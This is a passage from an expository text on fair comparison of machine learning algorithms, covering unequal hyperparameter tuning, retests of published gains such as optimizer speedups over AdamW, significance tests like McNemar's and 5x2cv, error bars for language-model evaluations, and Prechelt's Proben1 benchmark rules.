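A researcher can avoid selection bias and still make an unfair comparison by tuning one algorithm more than the other. Suppose randomly chosen settings give an average true accuracy of 85%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, for both an old and a new algorithm. The researcher tries one setting for the old algorithm and 20 for the new one, correctly identifies the best of the 20, and tests both classifiers on fresh data. The new algorithm's classifier will be 3.7 points more accurate on average. This difference would persist on a larger test set, but it comes from trying 19 more settings for the new algorithm.

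The company that makes Dietterich's blood-cell instrument needs the better classifier and has no reason to care why it is better. The classifier's lead is misleading only when it is used as evidence about the two algorithms, which is how most papers use it.

Duin (1996), in *A Note on Comparing Classifiers*, doubted that a fair comparison with neural networks was possible. He argued that a straightforward comparison needs automatic classifiers, which require no decisions from the user. The nearest-neighbour rule is automatic because everyone who applies it to the same data gets the same classifier. With a neural network, the result also depends on how well the user chooses its size, its learning rate and when to stop training. Duin regarded this flexibility as one of the main characteristics of neural networks, and it would be lost if the user's decisions were forbidden. If they were allowed,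 the comparison would test the user as well as the network. He therefore wrote that the question of whether neural networks are better or worse than traditional methods "might be undecidable".

Researchers can write their tuning decisions into a program. If the program tries a stated list of settings within a stated budget and keeps the best, tuning and training together form an automatic algorithm, and nested cross-validation can measure how well it performs. Varma and Simon define a tuned classifier this way. Cawley and Talbot go further and say that comparing algorithms without their tuning procedures no longer seems meaningful.

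This reply works for any procedure that someone can specify. It leaves Duin's original question open, because an expert tuning by hand may think of a setting that is not on the list. To settle that question, researchers would have to give many experts the same data and the same amount of time, and the answer would hold only for similar experts. Duin was right about networks tuned by hand, but researchers can usually ask about a specified procedure instead, which they can test.

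However, the answer depends on the tuning budget. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for neural network training algorithms, shows this because its rules treat tuning as part of the algorithm. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In external tuning, entrants supply one range of settings for all tasks, and the best trial on each task counts. In self-tuning, one configuration has to work for all nine tasks, which include speech recognition and translation, and any time the algorithm spends trying out settings counts against it. All entries run on the same hardware and are judged by how quickly they reach a target score.

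Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 configurations of each of four algorithms. In the table, a score of 1 means reaching the target in exactly the time allowed, and 2 means reaching it in half that time.

| Algorithm | Settings to tune | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
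| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

NAdamW is the best choice for someone who wants one configuration for everything, and Muon for someone who can tune for each task. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the highest expected score, because only 1% of its configurations did very badly, compared with at least 70% for each of the others. (The figures in the last column are each the best of 100 scores, so selection bias probably inflates them a little.)

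Giving each algorithm the same number of trials isn't obviously fair either. Trying three values of every setting in all combinations takes 27 trials for NAdamW and 2,187 for AdEMAMix. One can argue that AdEMAMix deserves more trials because it has more to tune, or that needing more trials is a defect that the comparison should expose. Kasimbeg and colleagues take the second view, arguing that nobody has an unlimited budget. That seems right for a practical recommendation, but it is too strict for finding out what an algorithm can do at its best.

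### Retests that gave the older method its turn

From 2017 to 2020, retests in three fields found that many published gains shrank or disappeared when the competing methods were tuned equally, which suggests that unequal effort was not rare.

The first field was language modelling, where a network predicts the next word of a text. The standard design was the LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at each word, and researchers had published a series of more complex designs with better scores. Melis and colleagues used an automatic program to tune both the old and new designs. They reported in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) that standard LSTMs beat the more recent models, including one designed by another network. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported a record score with a plain LSTM. Both papers relied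 on good regularisation, techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, so the LSTM's gains came from better training methods as well as better settings.

Melis and colleagues acknowledged that the same exercise would take far more computation in machine translation, where the datasets are much larger. They asked authors to state when a model introduces many new settings or works well only when its settings fall within a narrow range.

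*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With enough tuning and random restarts, most versions reached similar scores. None consistently beat a version of the original method. Lucic and colleagues suggested that reported improvements could owe more to bigger computing budgets than to fundamental changes in the algorithm.

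In metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues tuned every method by cross-validation with an automatic search, which greatly narrowed the differences between them. The contrastive loss, the simple method the field started with, did about as well as its successors, although the published papers show accuracy rising steadily over the years. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the result as a warning.

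A retest can also be biased the other way, against new methods, because the tester may search a range of settings that suits an old, familiar method but leaves out the best settings for a new one. A finding that all methods perform about equally is therefore more convincing when the search was wide and the new methods at least matched their published scores.

### Optimizers in 2025 and 2026

The same dispute has arisen again over optimizers, the rules that use gradients from backpropagation to update the weights. Most developers of large language models use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains such models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does.

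Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the error on held-out text, and cycled through the settings until no change helped. They did this separately for several model sizes and amounts of training text. An optimizer's speedup is the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given error, divided by the amount that optimizer needs.

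Much of the claimed advantage came from a weak baseline. Several papers had trained AdamW with a learning rate taken from the recipe for GPT-3, an earlier language model. For a model with 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matched the speedup claimed for most of the new optimizers. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. Soap, whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately in their own paper, came closest to its published figure.

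Copying AdamW's settings to every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, makes the same point and calls for comparable tuning budgets for the optimizers being compared. It lists nine things to tune in AdamW before treating it as a strong baseline.

Some of the gains remained. For models with up to about 500 million weights, optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, such as Muon and Soap, were consistently about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion weights, they were only about 1.1 times as fast, and Muon no longer produced better results on ten language tasks, averaging 67.0% to AdamW's 67.2%. For models of this size, Wen and colleagues estimated the best settings from smaller models instead of searching again. A full search for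 AdamW confirmed the estimate in one case. If the estimates were less accurate for Muon, poorer tuning could explain part of its decline.

An algorithm's name may be a poor guide to what produced its score, as the latest AlgoPerf results show. Schedule-Free AdamW came first of 13 entries in the self-tuning contest, and an entry named AdEMAMix came second. AdEMAMix adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in gradually. The entrants had set the phase-in to 500,000 steps, but the tasks take between about 8,000 and 113,000, so the slow average was hardly used. Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that the runner-up was in effect a very well-tuned AdamW. Another entry, which did use the slow average, came twelfth.

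They also broke down the difference between two Muon entries, which scored 0.28 and 0.42. Moving to other software added 0.01, spreading the calculations over several processors added 0.02, and better settings added 0.11.

Even careful retests can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned its optimizers extensively, but ranked the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. The other study's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per batch. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000 because their hardware ran efficiently only with large batches. The other study also used lower learning rates in its larger experiments,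 carried over from smaller models. This is one side's account, but it suggests that each ranking could be right for the hardware its team tuned on.

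## Testing whether one algorithm is better than another

Two equally good algorithms, tuned with equal care, rarely get the same score. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a lead as large as the one observed. The estimate is reliable only if the test accounts for every source of random variation in the experiment, and some of the most popular tests of the 1990s did not.

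### The null hypothesis and paired results

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. For two learning algorithms A and B, Dietterich writes it as

Pr(f_A(x) is wrong) = Pr(f_B(x) is wrong).

Here f_A and f_B are the classifiers that the two algorithms produce from the same random training set of a fixed size, and x is a random new example. The probability is over both the training set and the example, so the hypothesis is about the algorithms rather than one pair of classifiers.

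The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis when p is below 5%. Rejecting a true hypothesis is a type I error, and with this threshold it should happen in at most 5% of the cases where the hypothesis is true. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is false. A test that always rejected would have perfect power, so comparing the power of two tests is only fair if both keep their type I error near the intended level.

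Testing both classifiers on the same examples makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two classifiers label 1,000 test examples as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 865 | 35 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 85 |

A's accuracy is 90% and B's is 88%. If each had been tested on its own 1,000 examples, the two variances would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.12)/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. A lead of 2 points would then be unremarkable. But the classifiers took the same test, and 85 examples were too hard for both. Those examples lower both scores equally and cancel in the difference. If b examples are right only for A and c only for B, out of h in total, the standard error of the difference is

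√(b + c − (b − c)²/h)/h,

which comes to 0.7 points here. Pairing has halved the standard error, which would otherwise have taken four times as many test examples.

### McNemar's test on fifty disagreements

Salzberg recommends looking only at the examples on which the classifiers disagree. In the table there are 50, and A is right on 35 of them. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of at least 35 heads in 50 tosses is

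Σ (from s = 35 to 50) 50!/(s!(50 − s)!) × (1/2)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0033.

Because B could just as easily have been ahead, the usual two-sided p-value is twice this, or 0.0066. With 30 wins instead of 35, the one-sided probability would be just over 10%, and the researcher could not reject the null hypothesis.

McNemar's test is a nearly identical calculation that avoids the long sum. Its statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c),

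and the null hypothesis is rejected at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. For 35 wins and 15 losses it is 19²/50 = 7.22, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. The 1 in the numerator corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers.

Salzberg considered it a weakness to ignore the examples on which the classifiers agree. If two classifiers disagree on only 50 of 100,000 examples, they behave almost identically, yet the p-value is the same as if they disagreed on 50 of 1,000. Salzberg was right about the size of the difference, which would be 0.02 percentage points with 100,000 examples and 2 points with 1,000. A confidence interval shows that size, unlike the p-value. With 1,000 examples, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

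McNemar's test has a more serious limit for comparing algorithms because the researcher trains each one only once, so the test doesn't measure how much results vary with the training data and starting weights. Dietterich advises using it only when that variation is small.

How small the variation from training needs to be depends on the size of the test set. Suppose two algorithms are equally good on average, but the true difference between their classifiers varies with the training set, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the classifiers disagree on 20% of examples. With 100 test examples, the noise from the test set is about 4.5 points, much larger than the variation from training, and a nominal 5% test would reject the null hypothesis about 5.6% of the time. With 10,000 test examples, the noise falls to 0.45 points and the test would reject about 42% of the time. Most of these rejections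 would correctly identify the better classifier, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that one algorithm is better.

### Dietterich's five tests

Dietterich compared McNemar's test with three others in common use and one of his own.

| Test | How it uses the data | Training runs per algorithm | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions | One split, treated as unpaired | 1 | Too high in some simulations | Low |
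| McNemar | One split, paired | 1 | Low | Moderate |
| Resampled t | About 30 random splits | 30 | Far too high | Not measured |
| Ten-fold cross-validated t | Ten folds | 10 | Up to about twice the target | Highest |
| 5×2cv t | Two-fold cross-validation, five times | 10 | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar |

His first experiment simulated two algorithms without training them. He divided an imaginary population into two equal groups. Algorithm A's error rate was half the average in one group and 1.5 times the average in the other, and algorithm B's rates were the reverse. Both therefore had the same overall error rate, but any sample with too many examples from one group would favour one of them. He meant this as a worst case. He drew 1,000 datasets of 300 examples, applied every test to each dataset, and counted how often each test found a difference.

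The test for two proportions failed because it treats paired results as unpaired, which makes it too lenient when the classifiers fail on different examples and too strict when they fail on the same ones. Two invented results on 100 test examples show both errors. In the first, the classifiers disagree on all 100 examples, and B is right on 58 and A on 42. In the second, they disagree on only 16, and B is right on all of them. Both are right on 42 of the remaining examples and wrong on the other 42. B's accuracy is 58% and A's is 42% in both cases, so the unpaired test gives the same p-value, about 0.02. The coin-toss calculation gives 0.13 for the first result and 0.00003 for the second.

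Real classifiers mostly misclassify the same examples. Dietterich suspected this is because most errors occur near the boundary between classes, whatever the algorithm. Because their errors overlap, the unpaired test had an acceptable type I error on real data but little power. He saw no justification for ever using it, since the paired version takes no extra work.

For the second experiment he needed two real algorithms with exactly equal accuracy, so he made the better one less accurate. He used C4.5 and the nearest-neighbour rule on three tasks: an artificial problem, recognising printed letters, and the diabetes data. Nearest neighbour was better on the first two tasks, so he distorted its measure of distance until its average accuracy matched C4.5's. On the diabetes data he made C4.5 make random errors. He repeated the matching for training sets of 270, 200 and 150 examples, the sizes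 the different tests use on a dataset of 300. Only the ten-fold t test exceeded its 5% target for false positives.

To measure power, he partly undid the damage to create differences of known size. The ten-fold t test detected them most often, though partly because it rejects the null hypothesis more often in general. On the letters task, the other tests detected even a true difference of 10 points only about a third of the time. With McNemar's test, for example, holding out a third of the 300 examples leaves 100 for testing. If the classifiers disagree on 40 of them, a 10-point lead means 25 wins and 15 losses. The statistic is then 9²/40 = 2.0, well short of the 3.84 needed to reject.

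Dietterich recommended the 5×2cv test for algorithms that can be run ten times and McNemar's test for those that can be run only once. He called these conclusions tentative because they rest on two algorithms and three datasets. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) later compared tests on five datasets. The k-fold t test had a type I error above 5% on all but one dataset, which is consistent with Dietterich's findings on the ten-fold t test. Two versions of McNemar's test adapted to cross-validation had type I errors below 5% on all five.

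### The 5×2cv statistic

Dietterich designed his test after finding that the cross-validated t statistic was sometimes too large, mainly because its numerator was the mean of the differences from the folds. Those differences are correlated, so averaging them can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion. When he used the difference from a single fold instead, the statistic behaved well.

The researcher splits the data into two halves at random, trains both algorithms on the first half and tests them on the second, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences in error rate, p⁽¹⁾ and p⁽²⁾, with mean p̄ and estimated variance

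s² = (p⁽¹⁾ − p̄)² + (p⁽²⁾ − p̄)².

After five such replications, the statistic is

t = p₁⁽¹⁾/√((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5),

where p₁⁽¹⁾ is the very first difference. The researcher compares it with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, so it has to exceed 2.57 in size. Two halves share no training examples, which is why Dietterich preferred two folds to ten. The price is that the test compares the algorithms on training sets of half the size. He settled on five replications because both fewer and more increased the type I error in his trials. With fewer, the variance estimate is noisy, and with more, the dependence between replications may start to matter.

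Suppose the five replications give these differences, in percentage points:

| Replication | First difference | Second difference | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The average of the variances is 1.5, so t = 4/√1.5 = 3.27 and the difference is significant. But the order of the halves is arbitrary. If the researcher had swapped them in the first replication, the same ten numbers would have given t = 2/√1.5 = 1.63, which is not significant.

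Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the original test's result could depend on the order of the differences, which should not matter, and proposed a version that uses all ten. The new test divides the sum of their squares by twice the sum of the five variances. In the example, the statistic is 47/15 = 3.1, which is below the threshold of 4.74, and reordering the differences cannot change it. In his simulations, the combined test had a lower type I error and higher power than the original.

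### Why repeated splits mislead a t test

The resampled t test was the most popular test in machine learning when Dietterich wrote. The researcher splits the data at random J times, records the difference between the algorithms each time, and divides the mean difference by s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the J differences. This formula is valid only if the differences are independent, but all the splits reuse one dataset. If one algorithm happens to do better on that dataset, it will also do better on most of the splits. Adding splits can make s/√J as small as the researcher likes, so any accidental imbalance in the data eventually becomes "significant". Dietterich's simulation confirmed that the type I error grows with the number of splits.

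Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out a correction. Let each difference have variance σ², and let any two have correlation ρ. Then

- the variance of their mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J),
- the average value of s² is σ²(1 − ρ).

To estimate the variance of the mean, one has to multiply s² by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). The ordinary t test multiplies it by 1/J alone, which is right only if ρ is zero.

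The correlation is unknown and hard to estimate, so they substituted a simple guess. If it made no difference which examples were in the training set, two splits would be related only through the test examples they share, and ρ would equal the share of the data used for testing. The second term then becomes the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set, and the corrected statistic is

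t = (mean difference)/√((1/J + n_test/n_train)·s²).

With 30 splits, each using two-thirds of the data for training and one-third for testing, the factor rises from 1/30 to 1/30 + 1/2, which is 16 times as large. The ordinary standard error is therefore a quarter of what it should be. If the guess about ρ is exactly right and the differences are normally distributed, a t test at the nominal 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 61% of the time.

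The correction also matters with ten-fold cross-validation. Suppose A beats B by 1.0 points on average over ten folds, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The ordinary statistic is 1.0/(1.2 × √0.1) = 2.64, above the threshold of 2.26 for 9 degrees of freedom. Each training set is nine times as large as its test set, so the corrected statistic is

1.0/(1.2 × √(1/10 + 1/9)) = 1.81,

and the difference is no longer significant.

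This use is approximate because the guess for ρ came from random splits with overlapping test sets, whereas cross-validation's test folds do not overlap. The fold scores are still correlated, but Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem rules out an unbiased correction from a single run, so the extra term only roughly allows for the correlation.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 samples of 300 printed letters, using a classification tree and a nearest-neighbour rule weakened in the same way as Dietterich's. The resampled t test rejected the null hypothesis far too often. The corrected test rejected it about as often as it should, or slightly less, and was more powerful than the 5×2cv test. Using more than 15 splits helped little, as the formula implies, because its second term doesn't shrink as the number of splits, J, grows. Unlike Dietterich, they also found that a t test on a single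 split, which is closely related to McNemar's test, rejected too often.

They offered a second method for researchers who prefer to be cautious. It divides the data into two halves, runs the whole comparison separately on each, and squares the gap between the two results. Averaging this over five to ten divisions gives an estimate of the variance. The halves have no examples in common, so the two results are independent. Smaller training sets should also make the results more variable, so the estimate tends to be too high, which is the safer error. The method requires several times more computing.

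### One hundred and fifty-four comparisons

A test with a correct type I error can still mislead a researcher who uses it many times. Salzberg describes a study that tried 14 variations of several algorithms on 11 datasets and compared each result with a default classifier, which makes 154 tests at the 5% level. If there were no real differences at all, the expected number of significant results would be 154 × 0.05 = 7.7. The chance of at least one would be

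1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴ = 0.9996,

or 99.96%, if the tests were independent. They were not, because many used the same data, so that second figure is only a rough guide. The expected 7.7 does not depend on independence.

To keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, each of the 154 tests needs a threshold of about 0.0003. Dividing 5% by the number of tests gives nearly the same figure and is known as the Bonferroni correction. It is strict, but it keeps the chance below 5% even when the tests are related. A's 35 wins out of 50 would not pass, because their p-value of 0.0066 is about 20 times the threshold.

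Holm's procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction and loses less power. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, read five years of papers from ICML, a leading conference, and found that few researchers used any correction. Only a handful of papers a year applied Bonferroni's, although many tested every pair of algorithms.

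### Many datasets, one test

Demšar proposes testing across datasets instead of testing each one separately. To test whether A is generally better than B, the difference between their scores on each dataset is treated as one measurement, so the sample size is the number of datasets. Cross-validation is used only to produce the score for each dataset, not to estimate its variance, so the overlap between training sets no longer invalidates the test. Noise in the individual scores still affects the test because it makes the differences vary more across datasets, although Dietterich had complained that such tests ignore this uncertainty.

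An ordinary t test on these differences can mislead, because a gain of 2 points on one dataset may not mean the same as 2 points on another, and one extreme result can dominate the average. Demšar therefore recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which uses only the order of the differences. His example compares C4.5 on 14 datasets with and without tuning the minimum number of examples at the end of a branch. Tuning raised the area under the ROC curve on ten datasets, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on two.

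The researcher ranks the 14 differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the improvements and losses separately, splitting the ranks of ties equally between the two sums. The improvements total 93 and the losses 12. With 14 datasets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Both losses were small (0.005 and 0.008), while the largest gain was 0.063.

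The sign test is simpler and weaker because it only counts wins. With the ties split, tuning wins on 11 of 14 datasets. Demšar calls this significant, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057, just above the 0.05 threshold. His table of critical values fits a one-sided test better than the two-sided test named in its caption.

Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on their own dataset, but this can miss a real difference between algorithms. Demšar gives the example of an algorithm that wins on all 1,000 datasets tested, never by a significant margin. Luck could explain any one of those wins but not all 1,000, yet the count of significant wins would be zero.

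For more than two algorithms he recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the algorithms on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. He compared four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets:

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 3.143 |
| Branch size tuned | 2.000 |
| Pruning tuned | 2.893 |
| Both tuned | 1.964 |

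If all four versions were equivalent, each would have an average rank of about 2.5. The test statistic, in an improved form due to Iman and Davenport, is 3.69 against a threshold of 2.85, so there is some difference. A second test is needed to find which versions differ, and its result depends on which comparisons the researcher makes. If the researcher compares every pair, two versions must be at least 1.25 ranks apart (the Nemenyi test). The largest gap is 1.18, so no pair passes. If the researcher asks only whether tuning improves on the default, there are three comparisons instead of six. Under Holm's procedure, tuning the branch size then shows an improvement, either alone or together with tuning the pruning.

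Both analyses are legitimate, but the researcher has to choose between them before seeing the results. Another weakness of average ranks is that the gap between A and B depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Adding several near-copies of B that score slightly better than B but worse than A pushes B further down the ranking, although neither A nor B has changed.

### Two stable algorithms, one unstable comparison

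Claims about a single dataset still need a single-dataset test. Recent theory established that if an algorithm is stable, the ordinary error bar on its cross-validation score is valid for the average accuracy of the classifiers trained in that run. But Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) showed in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that the same formula can fail for the difference between two stable algorithms, even with ideal data and however large the sample.

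When two good algorithms learn from more and more data, their predictions converge, and the difference between their errors shrinks towards zero. The random variation that the error bar measures shrinks with it. It is then not enough for the effect of one training example to be small. It has to be small compared with a quantity that is itself disappearing. Bayle and colleagues express this as relative stability:

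r = n·γ/σ².

Here n is the size of the training set. When two algorithms are compared, σ² is the variance of the expected difference in loss across new examples. γ is the average squared change in that difference when one training example is replaced, after removing any change in its overall average. The theorem behind the error bar requires r to approach zero as n grows.

They studied the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak weights to exactly zero, and soft-thresholding, a simpler relative. Soft-thresholding starts with the ordinary least squares weights, moves each towards zero by λ/n, and sets any that would cross zero to zero. They compared two versions, with penalties λ and λ + 1, where λ is around √n, about the size cross-validation tends to select.

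The problem comes from attributes that have no real effect. Their estimated weights are pure noise, typically of order 1/√n, which is also the order of the threshold λ/n. The two versions differ by exactly 1/n when a weight lies clearly above the threshold, and they don't differ when it lies below, because both set it to zero. Replacing one training example moves the weight by about 1/n, so the weight crosses the threshold with probability about 1/√n. Crossing changes the difference between the versions by about 1/n, so the average squared change is about 1/n² × 1/√n, or 1/n^2.5. Since σ² is of order 1/n², r is of order n × n²/n^2.5 = √n, which grows with the sample instead of vanishing.

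| What is assessed | σ² | γ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-thresholding alone | constant | 1/n² | 1/n |
| Two versions of soft-thresholding | 1/n² | at least 1/n^2.5 | at least √n |
| Two versions of ridge regression (simulated) | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | 1/n |

Bayle and colleagues proved that the Lasso, too, is stable on its own but unstable in comparisons. Ridge regression shrinks weights smoothly, with no threshold below which it sets them to zero, and its comparisons were stable in simulation. Soft-thresholding comparisons were also stable when every attribute had a real effect, but a single useless attribute is enough to make them unstable.

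They then simulated ten-fold cross-validation with ten attributes, six of them useless, and between 100 and 100,000 examples. The intervals for a single algorithm were accurate, but those for the difference between two algorithms were too narrow, even with more data. They got the same result when they chose the penalty by an inner cross-validation, as a careful researcher would.

The proof establishes the instability, but the evidence that the intervals fail comes from simulations, and it is still unknown whether instability always makes them fail. The result also doesn't show how common the problem is with neural networks or decision trees. But comparing two versions of one method that differ in a single setting is one of the most common experiments in the field, and a researcher can't assume that the error bar is valid just because each version is stable.

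Bayle and colleagues offer a method that is safe but gives wider intervals. The researcher computes a 97.5% interval for each algorithm separately. The lower limit for the difference is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second, and the upper limit is the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. The result covers the true difference at least 95% of the time in large samples if both separate intervals are valid, but it loses the benefit of pairing. For two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 88% and ordinary binomial uncertainty on 1,000 examples, it would give a margin of about ±4.4 points, compared with ±1.4 for the paired interval. When the question is only about two trained classifiers, a separate test set avoids the difficulty because the training examples no longer contribute to the uncertainty.

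### Error bars for language models

Evaluations of trained language models are usually of this simpler kind. The researcher puts a fixed set of questions to a fixed model, so training data and starting weights add no random variation. The remaining variation comes from which questions are in the set and which answers the model gives, since most models choose their words partly at random.

Let x be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. With n independent questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

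(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K)/n.

The first term reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the second the randomness of the answers. Suppose a model always gets 60% of the questions right and has an even chance on the others, so that its accuracy is 80%. Var(x) is 0.06 and the average of x(1 − x) is 0.10. With 500 questions:

| Answers per question | Standard error, points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
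| 4 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.1 |

Repeated answers reduce the error, but only to a minimum of 1.1 points, because the questions are still the same 500. A researcher who treated four answers to each question as 2,000 independent results would report an error of 0.9 points, which is below that minimum.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this approach for language-model developers. He treats the questions as a sample from a larger population and recommends comparing two models question by question. The scores of leading models on popular question sets had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by about 30%.

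Miller also warned about questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. An error in interpreting the passage may make all the answers wrong, so these questions give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. With groups of m questions and a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of the average score is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error is about 1.7 times as large. Miller found real question sets where allowing for groups more than tripled the standard error.

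These formulas rely on the normal curve, which is a poor approximation for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against them in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that averages of many independent values follow a normal curve.) For example, if a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the formula √(a(1 − a)/h) gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known to be exactly 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets a perfect score 21% of the time, so its 95% interval misses the true accuracy at least that often. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals among other replacements. If we assume beforehand that every accuracy is equally likely, 30 correct answers out of 30 give a 95% interval from about 89% to 99.9%.

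A large enough set of questions matters as much as the right formula. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, detecting a true difference of 1 point with 80% power takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10/0.01² ≈ 7,800 questions.

With 500 questions, the smallest difference a researcher can detect with that power is about 4 points, so failing to find a difference on such a set is weak evidence that two models are equal. To support a claim of equality, the researcher has to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Knopov and Shvai developed this kind of equivalence test for experiments with repeated training runs, where the test must also account for variation between seeds.

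## Shared benchmarks and how well reported gains hold up

Other researchers can check a comparison of two algorithms only if they can get the same data and use it in the same way. A benchmark makes this possible by combining a shared dataset with rules for using it. But a whole field may then try its algorithms on the same few test sets for years, which creates problems that no single study can correct.

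### Prechelt's collection and its rules

Prechelt published *Proben1* in 1994, after finding that neural network papers used few problems. He listed the excuses he expected for this: training takes too long, other people's programs are unavailable, real data are hard to find and tedious to prepare, and nobody's results are comparable. He answered the first by saying that "it's your computer that must do the work, not you!" A ready-made collection of problems would deal with most of the other excuses.

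The collection has 45 datasets for 15 problems from 12 domains. Four of the problems are versions of the same heart disease data, and each problem comes in three different orders. Eleven problems ask for a class and four for a quantity, such as a building's energy consumption. Prechelt tied the design to four requirements for a good benchmark test:

| Requirement | Common fault | What *Proben1* provides |
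|---|---|---|
| Volume | Results on one or two problems | 15 problems, ready to use |
| Validity | Adjusting the network on the test set | A separate validation set, and rules for using it |
| Reproducibility | Missing settings, vague description of the data | Exact data files, and a checklist of what to report |
| Comparability | Same data, but different encodings or splits | Fixed encodings and splits, standard error measures |

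The fixed encodings matter because a network accepts only numbers, so someone has to decide how to represent a mushroom's colour or a missing blood test. In *Proben1*, an attribute with m categories usually becomes m inputs, with one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Where many values are missing, an extra input indicates whether the value is missing.

The order of the examples in each file determines the split. The first half is the training set, the next quarter the validation set and the last quarter the test set. Prechelt thought that vague descriptions of the split were probably the worst obstacle to reproducing published results. Giving only the number of examples in each part is not enough, since in an extreme case all the training examples could belong to one class. The three orders of each problem give three different splits, so researchers can see how much their results depend on the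 split.

Other rules limit what researchers can select after seeing their results. They should train 10 or 30 networks and report the mean and standard deviation of the test error. If they also report the "best" network, they must choose it by its training or validation error, so it often will not have the lowest test error. To leave out runs that failed to converge, they must discard exactly half of all runs, again without looking at the test set. Prechelt also preferred error rates to accuracies, because 98% accuracy looks only slightly better than 96%, while 2% error is plainly half of 4%.

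*Proben1*'s fixed encodings make it useless for studying how to encode data, and its mushroom problem is so easy that a network without hidden units gets every test example right. In *Benchmarking of learning algorithms*, a review of the available collections written for a workshop, Prechelt (1995) called *Proben1* the easiest to use and the best for reproducible experiments, but also inflexible and small, with too few published results. He named DELVE, a University of Toronto collection with its own procedures and a store of results, as the proposed new standard.

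### One hundred groups and two equal algorithms

Comparable results show that most new algorithms do not beat every older one on every problem, and journals usually rejected papers that showed "lack of progress". Prechelt wanted journals to accept such papers. He argued that if an idea is plausible and the experiments are thorough, learning that it does not work improves the field's understanding. As long as only improvements count, researchers have little reason to run broad, comparable tests, because these make a paper harder to publish.

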